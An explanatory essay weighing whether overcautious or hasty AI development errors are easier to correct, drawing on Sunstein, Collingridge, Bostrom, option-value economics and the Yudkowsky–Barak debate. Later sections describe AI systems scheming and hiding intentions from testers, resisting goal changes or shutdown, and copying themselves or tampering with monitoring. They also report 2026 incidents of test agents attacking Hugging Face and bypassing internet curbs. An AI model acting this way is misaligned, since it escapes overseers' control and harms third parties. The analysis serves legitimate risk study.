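# Whether errors of excessive caution are easier to correct than errors of haste in AI development

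## What do the symmetry objection and the reply to it say?

In debates about how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI), people who want to slow down often argue that haste could do irreversible harm, and their critics answer that delay does irreversible harm too. The two sides might disagree, for example, about whether a developer that has built a powerful AI system should launch it now or in five years.

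The developer can make two kinds of error. An error of haste is developing or deploying a technology sooner than would have been best, given its true dangers. The developer makes this error by launching now if the system is more dangerous than it looks and five more years of work would have made it safe. An error of excessive caution is delaying or forgoing a technology for longer than would have been best, given its true dangers and benefits. The developer makes this error by holding the system back if it is already safe and would speed up medical research. Nobody knows the true dangers when the choice is made, so a decision to launch or delay can be sensible on the evidence and still turn out to be an error in this sense.

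The usual case for waiting is that the worst result of a hasty launch would be final. If the system caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been), nobody could learn from the mistake and try again. The critic's symmetry objection is that irreversibility supports neither side, because delay also causes irreversible losses. During a five-year wait, people die of diseases that the system would have helped to cure, and launching it afterwards does not bring them back.

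### Risks on all sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) gives a general form of the objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He writes about health and environmental regulation, and he criticizes the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He accepts weak versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He regards that as close to a truism. He objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the economic cost is high. It also requires whoever wants to go ahead to prove that the activity is safe.

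Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no direction. Every action creates some risk, and so does inaction. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids regulating, leaving things alone, and everything in between.

He describes two ways in which a precaution can create risks of its own. First, it can withhold benefits. If a regulator requires very long testing of new medicines, it protects some patients from bad drugs, but others may die waiting for good ones (the "drug lag"). Second, it can lead people to use substitutes that have their own risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water may cost so much that small water companies close and their customers dig private wells that contain more arsenic.

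Sunstein does not discuss AI, but the withheld benefit and the substitute both have counterparts in the launch decision. The withheld benefit is a cure, and the patients who miss it are harmed. The substitute might be a system that a less careful competitor launches while the first developer waits.

Sunstein's argument implies that nobody can settle the launch question by naming a terrible thing that might follow from one of the two options. It doesn't show that any particular precaution is unwise. On genetically modified food, for example, he says he is not claiming that the benefits outweigh the risks, only that the strong principle rules out both banning the food and allowing it.

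Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the strong principle helpful, even if it is empty. People dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and they measure both from the way things are now. They therefore see a death that an AI system causes as a loss, but a death that it would have prevented as part of the ordinary course of events. Because they overlook the risks of going without the system, the principle seems to give guidance.

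A preference for insurance doesn't save the argument for precaution either. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than run a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80). That preference favours precaution when precaution is the safe option, but it doesn't help someone choose when both options could lead to disaster.

### Two meanings of irreversibility

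A defender of caution can narrow the argument from risk in general to irreversible risk. Sunstein (2008) examines this move in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. He begins by noting that all losses are irreversible because time is linear, which threatens to make the term meaningless. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon when he could have worked, he can't get the afternoon back. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, the oil that would have come to market in those years does not come then. The same is true of an AI launch delayed by five years.

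Whether an act is reversible depends on how narrowly one describes it. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else that May. Described that narrowly, every act is irreversible. Permanence alone is also no reason for alarm. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but that does not justify a special principle to protect wisdom teeth.

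Sunstein thinks two meanings of irreversibility survive this objection. One, which he takes from economics, is lost flexibility. An act is irreversible in this sense when it prevents a different choice that people might prefer once they know more. For example, couples have much more reason to preserve their freedom before marrying where divorce is difficult than where it is easy. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of a choice that keeps other choices open while people are still learning something relevant.

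The meaning he takes from environmental ethics is the loss of something unique. When a species dies out, people lose something money can't replace, because they never valued it in the way they value money. He adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to protect a species or a beach. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), a later article, extends both meanings to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics.

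Irreversibility can mean lost flexibility or the loss of something unique, but neither meaning settles whether to wait. A developer who waits can still launch next year, while one who has launched may be unable to recall the system. But Sunstein warns that precautions also remove options. A firm cannot recover the money it has spent on cutting emissions, even if the cuts prove pointless. "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility," he writes. Unique losses also occur on both sides, since a person who dies in the third year of a delay is as irreplaceable as a person whom the AI system kills. Under either meaning, the choice still depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, even if one adopts the special precautionary principle that Sunstein sketches for irreversible harm.

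### Three tests of correction

Someone replying to the symmetry objection can accept all of this, including that both errors lose something for good, and still ask which error leaves people able to put things right. Sunstein himself argues that when one harm is irreversible, the other is reversible, and nobody is sure how the harms and benefits compare, it is worth giving up something extra to avoid the irreversible harm. According to the correctability reply, which applies this argument to AI, errors of excessive caution are limited and people can correct them, while errors of haste can end all correction.

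"Correct" covers three different achievements, and the argument gets slippery when they run together.

- Can anyone notice the error?
- Can anyone stop the policy that embodies it?
- Can anyone make good the damage?

An error is fully correctable only if the answer to each of these questions is yes, and many errors are only partly correctable. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so they would remain even after the world noticed the problem and stopped emitting them. Errors of caution can also be only partly correctable. An overcautious drug regulator may learn that a medicine works and approve it the next day, which stops the error but doesn't help the patients who died waiting.

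The British historian of science David Collingridge worked on a closely related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) sets out his argument, with its key passages, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" is that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of the motor car, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time anyone could measure the pollution, so much else depended on cars that change was slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it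 in social and economic life. This process therefore makes an error hard to stop while it is making the error noticeable.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. If such a decision is mistaken, people can discover the mistake quickly and cheaply, and it imposes only small costs, which they can eliminate quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, draw two further measures from his book. The "control cost" of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy once the decision has proved mistaken. A technology is "insensitive to error" when people need little time to find and remedy a mistake and the mistake makes little difference to the final pay-off.

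These criteria match the three tests fairly well. Quick and cheap discovery corresponds to noticing, control cost to stopping the policy and some of the repair, and the elimination of costs to making good.

There are two differences, though. First, Collingridge counts time and money, so for him correctability comes in degrees. Sunstein similarly argues that the useful question about reversibility is often how much it would cost to restore what was there before. Second, and more important for the argument about AI, a mistaken decision can do well by Collingridge's standard even if nobody repairs much, provided that it did little damage. Someone who defends caution may therefore be entitled to claim that the damage from delay is small without being entitled to claim that people can repair it, or the reverse.

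The criteria do not favour holding back over building. Collingridge was thinking of technologies such as nuclear power and large irrigation schemes, where long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure make mistakes slow to undo. But a moratorium is also a decision, and one can judge it by the same criteria, asking how quickly anyone would discover that it was mistaken and how hard it would be to lift.

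Croy objects that the advice is less useful than it sounds. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can estimate how much early in the technology's life. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. The advice to keep options open has a similar problem, because any decision closes some options and opens others, and a person needs a forecast to tell which are worth having. Croy argues that a person in complete ignorance has no reason to prefer the correctable path to any other. He adds that for pressing problems, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be equally or more reasonable.

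If Croy is right, ignorance alone cannot support the correctability reply. The reply also depends on definite claims about how bad each kind of mistake could be and what a delay would achieve.

### The reply in five premises

Five claims are enough to state it.

1. Some errors of haste end all correction. After an existential catastrophe nobody remains who could notice the error and repair it, or the survivors have permanently lost the power to do so.
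2. The cost of delay is limited. A five-year wait forfeits some benefits, and most of what the system could have done for people is still there to be had afterwards.
3. People can notice an error of excessive caution and stop it. If the system would have been safe, the developer finds this out and launches.
4. Waiting yields knowledge or safety. The launch in five years is less dangerous than the launch today, or the developer understands the danger better and can choose more wisely.
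5. What the delay preserves outweighs what it loses.

A rough inequality shows where each claim enters. Let *V* be the value of everything that follows a successful launch, and count a catastrophe as worth nothing. Let *p* be the chance that a launch now ends in catastrophe, *q* the chance that a launch in five years does, and *C* the total cost of the delay. Launching now is worth (1 − *p*)*V* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *C*. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

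(*p* − *q*)*V* > *C*.

The claim about haste is that *p* is above zero and that a catastrophe forfeits the whole of *V*. The claim that the losses from delay are limited puts a ceiling on *C*. The claim that people can notice and stop an error of caution keeps the wait at five years, so *C* stops growing. The claim about what waiting yields is, in this simple version, that *q* is smaller than *p*. Better understanding could also help by leading the developer to call off a bad launch, but the inequality leaves this out. The last claim is the inequality itself. With invented figures of 10% for *p* and 6% for *q*, the delay is worthwhile only if *C* is less than 4% of *V*.

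Each premise can fail while others hold. If five years pass and nobody learns anything, *q* equals *p*, the left-hand side is zero, and the delay has no benefit, however bad the catastrophe would be. If waiting does make the launch safer, the restriction may still outlast its purpose because nobody can show what the missing system would have done. The losses from delay then grow each year. This second case also shows that the premises are not wholly independent, since those losses may stay limited only if somebody ends the delay.

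If the first premise is false, and people could recover from the worst disaster a hasty launch could cause, then the two errors differ only in degree. Waiting might still be right on an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits. Refuting one premise therefore defeats this argument for caution but does not show that haste is the better policy.

### Which risks, and whose losses

Two more distinctions affect what goes into the inequality, and one concerns the kinds of danger that a delay changes. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, defines a state risk as one that comes from being in a particular state, and a step risk as one that comes from moving to a new state. It traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

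State risk accumulates for as long as the state lasts. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes from the transition itself, in this case the launch of a more capable AI system. Five years of preparation might reduce the step risk of the launch, but they would also add to the state risk from asteroids and from anything else that advanced AI might have helped to prevent. That added risk belongs in *C*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the situation before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. Someone who judged the state risks to be higher than the step risk would have a reason to hurry.

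The remaining distinction concerns whose losses count. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's recent wording, which contrasts a person-affecting perspective with an impersonal one. The person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts the interests of people who already exist, such as a seventy-year-old woman with a failing heart. If the system would lead to a treatment within three years, she may die because of a five-year delay. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what others do now, such as a child born in 2300. If humanity went extinct this century, no such child would ever live, whereas after a five-year delay children would probably still be born in 2300, though perhaps different ones.

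The choice of view changes both *V* and *C*. On the impersonal view, *V* includes every later generation, so even a small reduction in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. On the person-affecting view, *V* includes only people alive today, some of whom will die during the wait. According to the reading-group guide, this view favours speed because people alive today are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them.

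In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every kind of intellectual work. He takes the person-affecting side for the purpose of analysis. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays roulette risks their life for nothing, whereas the patient will die without the operation and may reasonably accept a high risk.

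The comparison with a patient fits each person now alive rather well, but it fits humanity less obviously, because humanity can continue after everyone now alive has died. In a note to a posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out because of length. He adds that an all-things-considered judgement about the best timing would have to include factors the paper does not cover.

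## Which mistakes of haste would be beyond correction?

The correctability reply starts from the claim that some errors of haste would make all later correction impossible. Most mistakes with AI don't do this. A company that launches a chatbot too early, for example, can usually withdraw it. Defenders of the reply therefore have to show that haste could also lead to a mistake that rules out correction, and that smaller mistakes might not give people enough warning to avoid it.

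### When one error ends the trials

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) separates endurable disasters from terminal ones. People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one kills or irreversibly cripples its victims. By this standard, humanity could endure a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, although either would be terminal for many individuals. An existential risk threatens humanity as a whole with a terminal outcome.

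People learned to handle most dangers by trial and error. After poisonings, car crashes and epidemics, the survivors changed what they did. Bostrom thinks this method cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left in a position to apply the lesson. People would have to foresee the danger and make sacrifices to prevent it before seeing a single example.

He counts the first atomic explosion as the first existential risk that humans created. Some people feared at the time that it might ignite the atmosphere, which we now know was physically impossible. The people who run a test like this can learn from it only if the fear is wrong, because otherwise they don't survive.

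Bostrom sees no smaller precedents for most of the serious existential risks. He makes one exception for meteors, because experience of small ones helps people estimate the chance of a large one. Much of the later argument about AI is over whether small AI failures can similarly help people estimate the chance of a catastrophic one.

### What would undo each mistake

We can use the three tests of correction (noticing an error, stopping it and repairing the damage) to distinguish more finely between the things that can go wrong with AI.

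Many developers host their models, running them on their own computers while customers use them over the internet. If a hosted model gives dangerous medical advice, users complain, and the developer can switch it off or go back to the previous version. The developer can repair only part of the damage, since a patient who followed the advice may be permanently harmed, but the mistake doesn't prevent people from doing better next time.

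Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that later discovers the model helps people make weapons can take down the download page but can't recall the copies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who generally favour making models widely available, note in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that nobody can control the further spread of such a model.

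The release therefore can't be undone, but people may still be able to correct its consequences. They can repair the software that the model helps criminals attack, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. These measures work only if defenders move faster than whoever is exploiting the model.

Even very large disasters might leave correction possible. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. They worry about economic upheaval, wars, biological weapons and AI-enabled police states, but think humanity could probably survive them all. They consider an AI that permanently takes power from humans a greater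 danger and harder to reverse.

People can survive a mistake, however, and still live for a very long time under an arrangement they cannot change. Writers on AI call this problem lock-in. *What is lock-in?* collects several definitions, one of which counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel has a narrower definition involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He considers values locked in if a single AGI-based agency makes the highest-level decisions and its values never change.

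Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, explain how such an arrangement could last. They look at what has destabilized institutions in the past:

- foreign powers intervened;
- rulers aged and died, and their successors wanted something else;
- new technologies and social changes favoured new values;
- people inside the institution rebelled.

AGI could weaken the usual limits on how long an institution can keep pursuing the same aims. A digital system does not age, and its owners can store copies in many places, compare them and repair any that have changed. Human soldiers and officials can refuse an order, but a state that relied on loyal AI systems would not need their consent. If the institution also governed the whole world, there would be no foreign power to intervene. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue fixed aims for millions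 of years, and plausibly much longer.

This claim is about technical feasibility and leaves open whether anyone would build such an institution. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. He called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written a detailed report, but their analysis remains theoretical because nobody has ever run an institution of the kind they describe.

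Under an AI-backed dictatorship, people might recognize the mistake and still be unable to correct it. If the system also shaped what children learned, later generations might not even notice it. The ten-year empire in Bostrom's example counts as endurable because it ends, and it would be terminal if there were no way to end it.

Humans could also lose control to the AI systems themselves. People might survive and know exactly what had gone wrong, while the systems resisted every attempt to change their goals or shut them down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, describes a similar mistake in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems from Earth. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote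 the software that pointed the antenna, and nobody ever regained contact. Another update would have fixed the fault, but the lander could no longer receive one.

Human extinction would leave nobody to notice the error, let alone correct it. Scher and colleagues think losing control of AI systems would plausibly lead to extinction. The systems might kill people to prevent them from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that took no account of human survival.

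Lock-in, loss of control and extinction would be beyond correction because they remove or disempower the people who would do the correcting. After a bad launch of a hosted model, the developer, the courts, the press and the voters are still in place. After lock-in or loss of control, they may still exist, but they no longer have the power to change what went wrong. Whether a mistake can be corrected is a separate question from how much immediate damage it does. A pandemic could kill far more people than a bloodless seizure of permanent power and still leave the survivors free to do better.

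### No second attempt

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue against the hope that developers could approach these outcomes gradually, testing weaker systems and fixing whatever goes wrong. They make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

They divide AI development into a Before, when the AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an After, when it could kill everyone if it chose to. Researchers have to align the AI, meaning give it goals that are safe for people, during Before, and the alignment has to hold during After. Researchers can run as many experiments as they like, but only on systems that have no real option of taking over.

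Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with deciding whether to make a colleague called Bob the dictator of a country. If Bob first behaved well as the mock dictator of a town, that would be weak evidence about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the real job.

Developers could try to trick a weak AI into believing that it is able to take over. But an AI that falls for the trick is different from one that can recognize a real opportunity. Developers could also try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power. They would need a theory of how its mind works and how it changes as it becomes more capable, and they could fully test that theory only by giving the AI a real opportunity to take over.

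In the essay on irretrievability, Yudkowsky adds cases of machines that failed even though people understood them far better than anyone understands current AI. NASA launched the Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it about eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve during the long flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics, had experience with earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but it could not reproduce the whole journey on the ground.

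Yudkowsky accepts that the probe would have failed much sooner without the earlier learning, but he denies that having some repeatable parts makes a whole project repeatable. A new company can redesign its shoe many times and still get only one chance to succeed before the money runs out. Similarly, developers could recover from any number of errors with weaker AI systems and still have only one attempt at the first system that could kill everyone. He had made this point earlier in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal."

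The Mars Observer shows that good tests can miss a fatal fault, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky himself says that most space probes succeed. But he argues that aerospace engineers start with designs that ought to work for well-understood reasons, and that AI developers have nothing comparable.

### Why not pause later?

A government that accepts all this might still prefer to let development continue for now and stop it when the danger is closer. Scher and colleagues answer this proposal in their draft agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise training using more than 10²².

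Their main answer is that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will acquire dangerous abilities. A government that plans to stop just short of the danger may find that developers have already reached it.

Stopping AI development late would also be harder than stopping it early. Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, governments can concentrate on controlling training, which at the frontier takes thousands of specialized chips. Afterwards they would also have to control who runs the model, which would require more intrusive supervision. In the meantime, chips would spread to more places, and governments that now saw AI as strategically important might build secret facilities.

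Better algorithms add to the problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of a given ability takes a third as many operations each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. That is below the level at which the agreement would require any supervision, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well as training.

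Haste may lead to an uncorrectable mistake before any disaster happens, if people neglect the means of halting AI development until they can no longer halt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to widespread technical knowledge, better algorithms and cheaper hardware, but they infer that it is already infeasible to confine powerful AI to a few organizations. In their view, the ability to pause that Scher and colleagues want to preserve may never have been very strong, and people would do better to prepare for mistakes.

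### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for this kind of preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about technological risk. He distinguished anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and recover from them.

Wildavsky objected to rules that demand proof of safety first, as the strong precautionary principle does. They forbid trials that might go wrong, but people discover many dangers and remedies only by trying things. He thought a society that followed such rules would have less knowledge and wealth to deal with the next surprise.

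Wildavsky sees trial and error as a way to accept small dangers in order to avoid large ones. This works only if errors are small enough to survive and appear early enough for someone to act on them. Bostrom's objection concerns errors that are too large to survive or appear too late to act on. One can accept both arguments and still not know which applies to AI.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts that any mistake of haste would be beyond correction. He argues that humans lack the power to create something that could annihilate humanity, and that they are strong enough to recover from the errors of ordinary scientific progress. Against people who fear superintelligence, this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, since they expect superintelligence to be more powerful than its makers.

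Narayanan and Kapoor give a more detailed reason to expect small errors first. They think AI will spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organizations trust a new system with important decisions only after it has performed well in less important ones. In their example, a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible might take the order literally and ignore traffic laws or try to steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it power over anything important.

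They treat a system that deceives its testers as a serious engineering problem of the same general kind, which developers can work on by examining the inside of the system and using other AI systems to help detect deception. They also propose further layers of defence against faults that get through. Operators can audit and monitor systems, install circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and design systems so that people can reverse their actions. Society can also protect likely targets, such as critical infrastructure.

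In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption offers little protection against deliberate attackers, who don't have to wait for an organization to change how it works. Their defense against such attackers is resilience, with the early internet as the main precedent. Self-spreading malware did billions of dollars of damage, and attackers had the advantage for a time. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting the most capable models would gain a few months at most, because models with published weights are so close behind.

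Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. Attack may remain much cheaper than defence for some technologies, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be able to use new AI tools before defenders finish strengthening their systems. The internet precedent does not settle this, because the worst attacks of that period left the defenders alive and their institutions intact.

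Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that some of their proposals could backfire if superintelligence arrived. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders if AI develops as they expect, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise policymakers to pursue such measures cautiously and to be more prepared to change course. That advice is reasonable for most policies but less useful for published weights, because a government that changes its mind can't recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and rivalry between armed forces is one of the more likely reasons for skipping the early, low-stakes stages.

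### Do serious failures arrive small and visible first?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares, that smaller failures would give warning of larger ones. The abilities of AI systems have so far grown continuously, and different skills pass the human level at different times, so he does not expect a single moment when AI becomes dangerous. He imagines a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and developers trusting each with somewhat more. If the models tended to pursue their own aims in secret, people would see failures that grew along the series. For a model to take everyone by surprise, every earlier version would have had to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in the rest of its work.

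Barak expects AI systems to become deeply integrated into infrastructure, and he agrees that if all of them then suddenly acted maliciously, the damage could be on the scale of extinction. But he thinks humanity would by that point have "had many shots and missed them all" rather than just one chance. He also allows that people might see these earlier failures and explain them away.

In the discussion of Barak's post, critics reply that gradual progress still ends in conditions that nobody has tested. One commenter gives an example with two levels of ability: *X*, at which a scheming AI (one that secretly pursues its own goals) can reliably avoid detection, and *Y*, at which AI systems could take over.

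If *X* is higher than *Y*, testers have a chance of catching scheming systems while those systems are still too weak to take over. If *Y* is much higher than *X*, the failures stay hidden for a long stretch of development. Developers would find less scheming in each new model but could not easily tell whether they had fixed the problem or the models had become better at hiding it. The systems they had already caught would be poor guides, because those were the ones bad at hiding.

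The example assumes that each hidden system is patient enough to leave the takeover to a later model. Barak finds this unlikely. One of his critics agrees that an AI might attempt a takeover with only a 10% chance of success if it expected more powerful systems to replace it. Such an attempt would warn people, but it wouldn't show them how a system behaves when it is confident of winning.

Nobody knows how *X* compares with *Y*. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observes that many of his opponents accept that there is a first critical attempt but disagree with him about how much of what people learn beforehand will carry over to it. A review in Lawfare similarly concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled what will happen before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, or whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

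The first premise of the correctability reply needs only a real risk that a fatal failure comes without sufficient warning, so it can hold even if the pessimists are not right about all this. Developers may run that risk again with each more capable model. If Barak is right, the risk is small, but it still depends on people acting on the warnings they get.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Two incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about how quickly people notice failures. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted its own investigation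 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a test of cyber abilities had joined the attack. In the other incident, agents reached Australia's Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI didn't learn of it until August.

In the Hugging Face case, people noticed the failure, stopped it and were able to investigate it, but they were slow to notice it. The victim disclosed the attack four days before the developer found that its own agents were probably behind it. In the Medicare case, the delay was at least a month. Repair was also incomplete. OpenAI paused some training in August, and Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that it did so again in September.

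This gives Barak some support, because serious failures did appear before a catastrophe and researchers could study them. The July attack fits less well with the gradual path that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, in which a system has to prove itself before anyone gives it access to something important. The agents reached an outside company during a test, though nobody had decided to trust them with that access.

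Contained incidents like this can show that safeguards fail, how long detection takes and whether repairs last. They are much weaker evidence about a system that could use the delay to evade control. OpenAI could still act against its agents a week after the attack ended because they had not escaped its control in the meantime. A more capable system might have spent that week copying itself to other computers or interfering with the monitoring.

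The record also includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. If other agents reached outside systems undetected, the list of known incidents would look the same. The share of known incidents that were contained is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all failures that people contain.

Small AI incidents may be a poor guide to large ones, because AI systems may behave differently once they can win. Small meteors are useful evidence about large ones because both obey the same physics, whether or not anyone is observing them. If the number of AI incidents fell next year, a developer would need a way to tell whether its models had become safer or better at avoiding detection before treating the fall as a reason to go faster.

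## What is it worth to keep a choice open when waiting also closes something?

If some mistakes of haste would be final, it seems sensible to learn more before risking one. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out what such a wait is worth, mostly for land development, roads and pollution. Their results support part of the correctability reply, but they also show that waiting can lose more than it gains, and that the same reasoning is sometimes grounds for a government to delay a restriction rather than a technology.

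### Why average outcomes undervalue waiting

Two papers from 1974 established the basic result. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered activities that damage nature irreversibly when the future value of the undamaged environment is uncertain. They concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict such activities somewhat. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

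This holds even for a risk-neutral planner, who cares only about the average outcome and would never pay extra for insurance. Sunstein's criticism of the insurance argument for precaution therefore does not apply here.

An invented example shows why. A developer can launch an AI system now or wait a few years. Launching now yields 10 units of benefit at once. Afterwards the system either turns out well, with probability 0.8, and yields another 100, or turns out badly, with probability 0.2, and causes a loss of 300. Nobody can undo the launch. On average, launching now is worth

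10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 300) = 30.

A developer that waits gives up the 10. If it learns nothing in the meantime, it faces the same gamble, worth 20, instead of the 30 it would get from launching now. If it learns whether the system is good, it launches a good system and abandons a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, which is 50 more than launching now.

Irreversibility alone does not make waiting better. Waiting is worth 20 to the developer who learns nothing and 80 to the one who learns the truth, although the launch is equally irreversible for both. The difference of 60 is the value of learning the truth before deciding whether to launch. A developer who has already launched gains nothing from learning the truth, because the launch cannot be undone.

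The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay has no benefit if nothing can resolve our ignorance.

The term "option value" can be confusing because economists use it for two quantities, which Traeger (2013) compares in *What's the Option?*. Quasi-option value, the concept that grew out of the 1974 papers, is what someone who waits gains from learning, which is 60 in the example. The other quantity, from the study of business investment, is what the freedom to wait adds to a choice between now and never, which is 80 − 30 = 50. The two differ by the 10 lost by waiting.

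A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify waiting. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. In the example, deferring costs 10 and certain knowledge is worth 60.

The size of the gain from a success does not affect this comparison. If a success brought 1,000 instead of 100, launching now would be worth 750 and waiting until fully informed would be worth 800, so the gap would still be 50. The knowledge is valuable only because it would prevent the launch of a bad system, since learning that the system is good would not change the decision to launch it.

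That result depends on a success being worth as much after the wait as before it. Suppose instead that waiting destroys 7% of that value. The average loss is then 5.6 in the original example and 56 in the larger one, where it is enough to make launching now the better choice. People who expect enormous benefits from AI can therefore accept the option-value argument and still want to hurry, if they think delay permanently forfeits some share of those benefits.

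### What can go wrong with waiting

The figure of 80 is based on the assumptions that waiting is certain to reveal the truth, does no lasting harm beyond the lost 10, and eventually ends. Introducing three quantities relaxes these assumptions.

- *q* is the chance that waiting reveals the truth. (In the earlier inequality the same letter stood for the danger of a later launch.)
- *L* is any permanent loss that waiting causes on top of the 10.
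- *s* is the chance that a temporary wait hardens into never launching.

A developer who waits ends up with an option worth 80 if the truth comes out and 20 if it does not, which averages 20 + 60*q*. If the wait never ends, that value drops to zero, so it has to be multiplied by (1 − *s*). The loss *L* occurs either way. Waiting is therefore worth

(1 − *s*)(20 + 60*q*) − *L*,

against 30 for launching now.

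Taken one at a time, the complications leave waiting the better choice over a wide range of values. If nothing else goes wrong, waiting is better when *q* exceeds 1/6. If we are certain to learn the truth and the wait is certain to end, waiting is better when *L* is below 50. If we are certain to learn the truth and there is no extra loss, waiting is better when *s* is below 62.5%.

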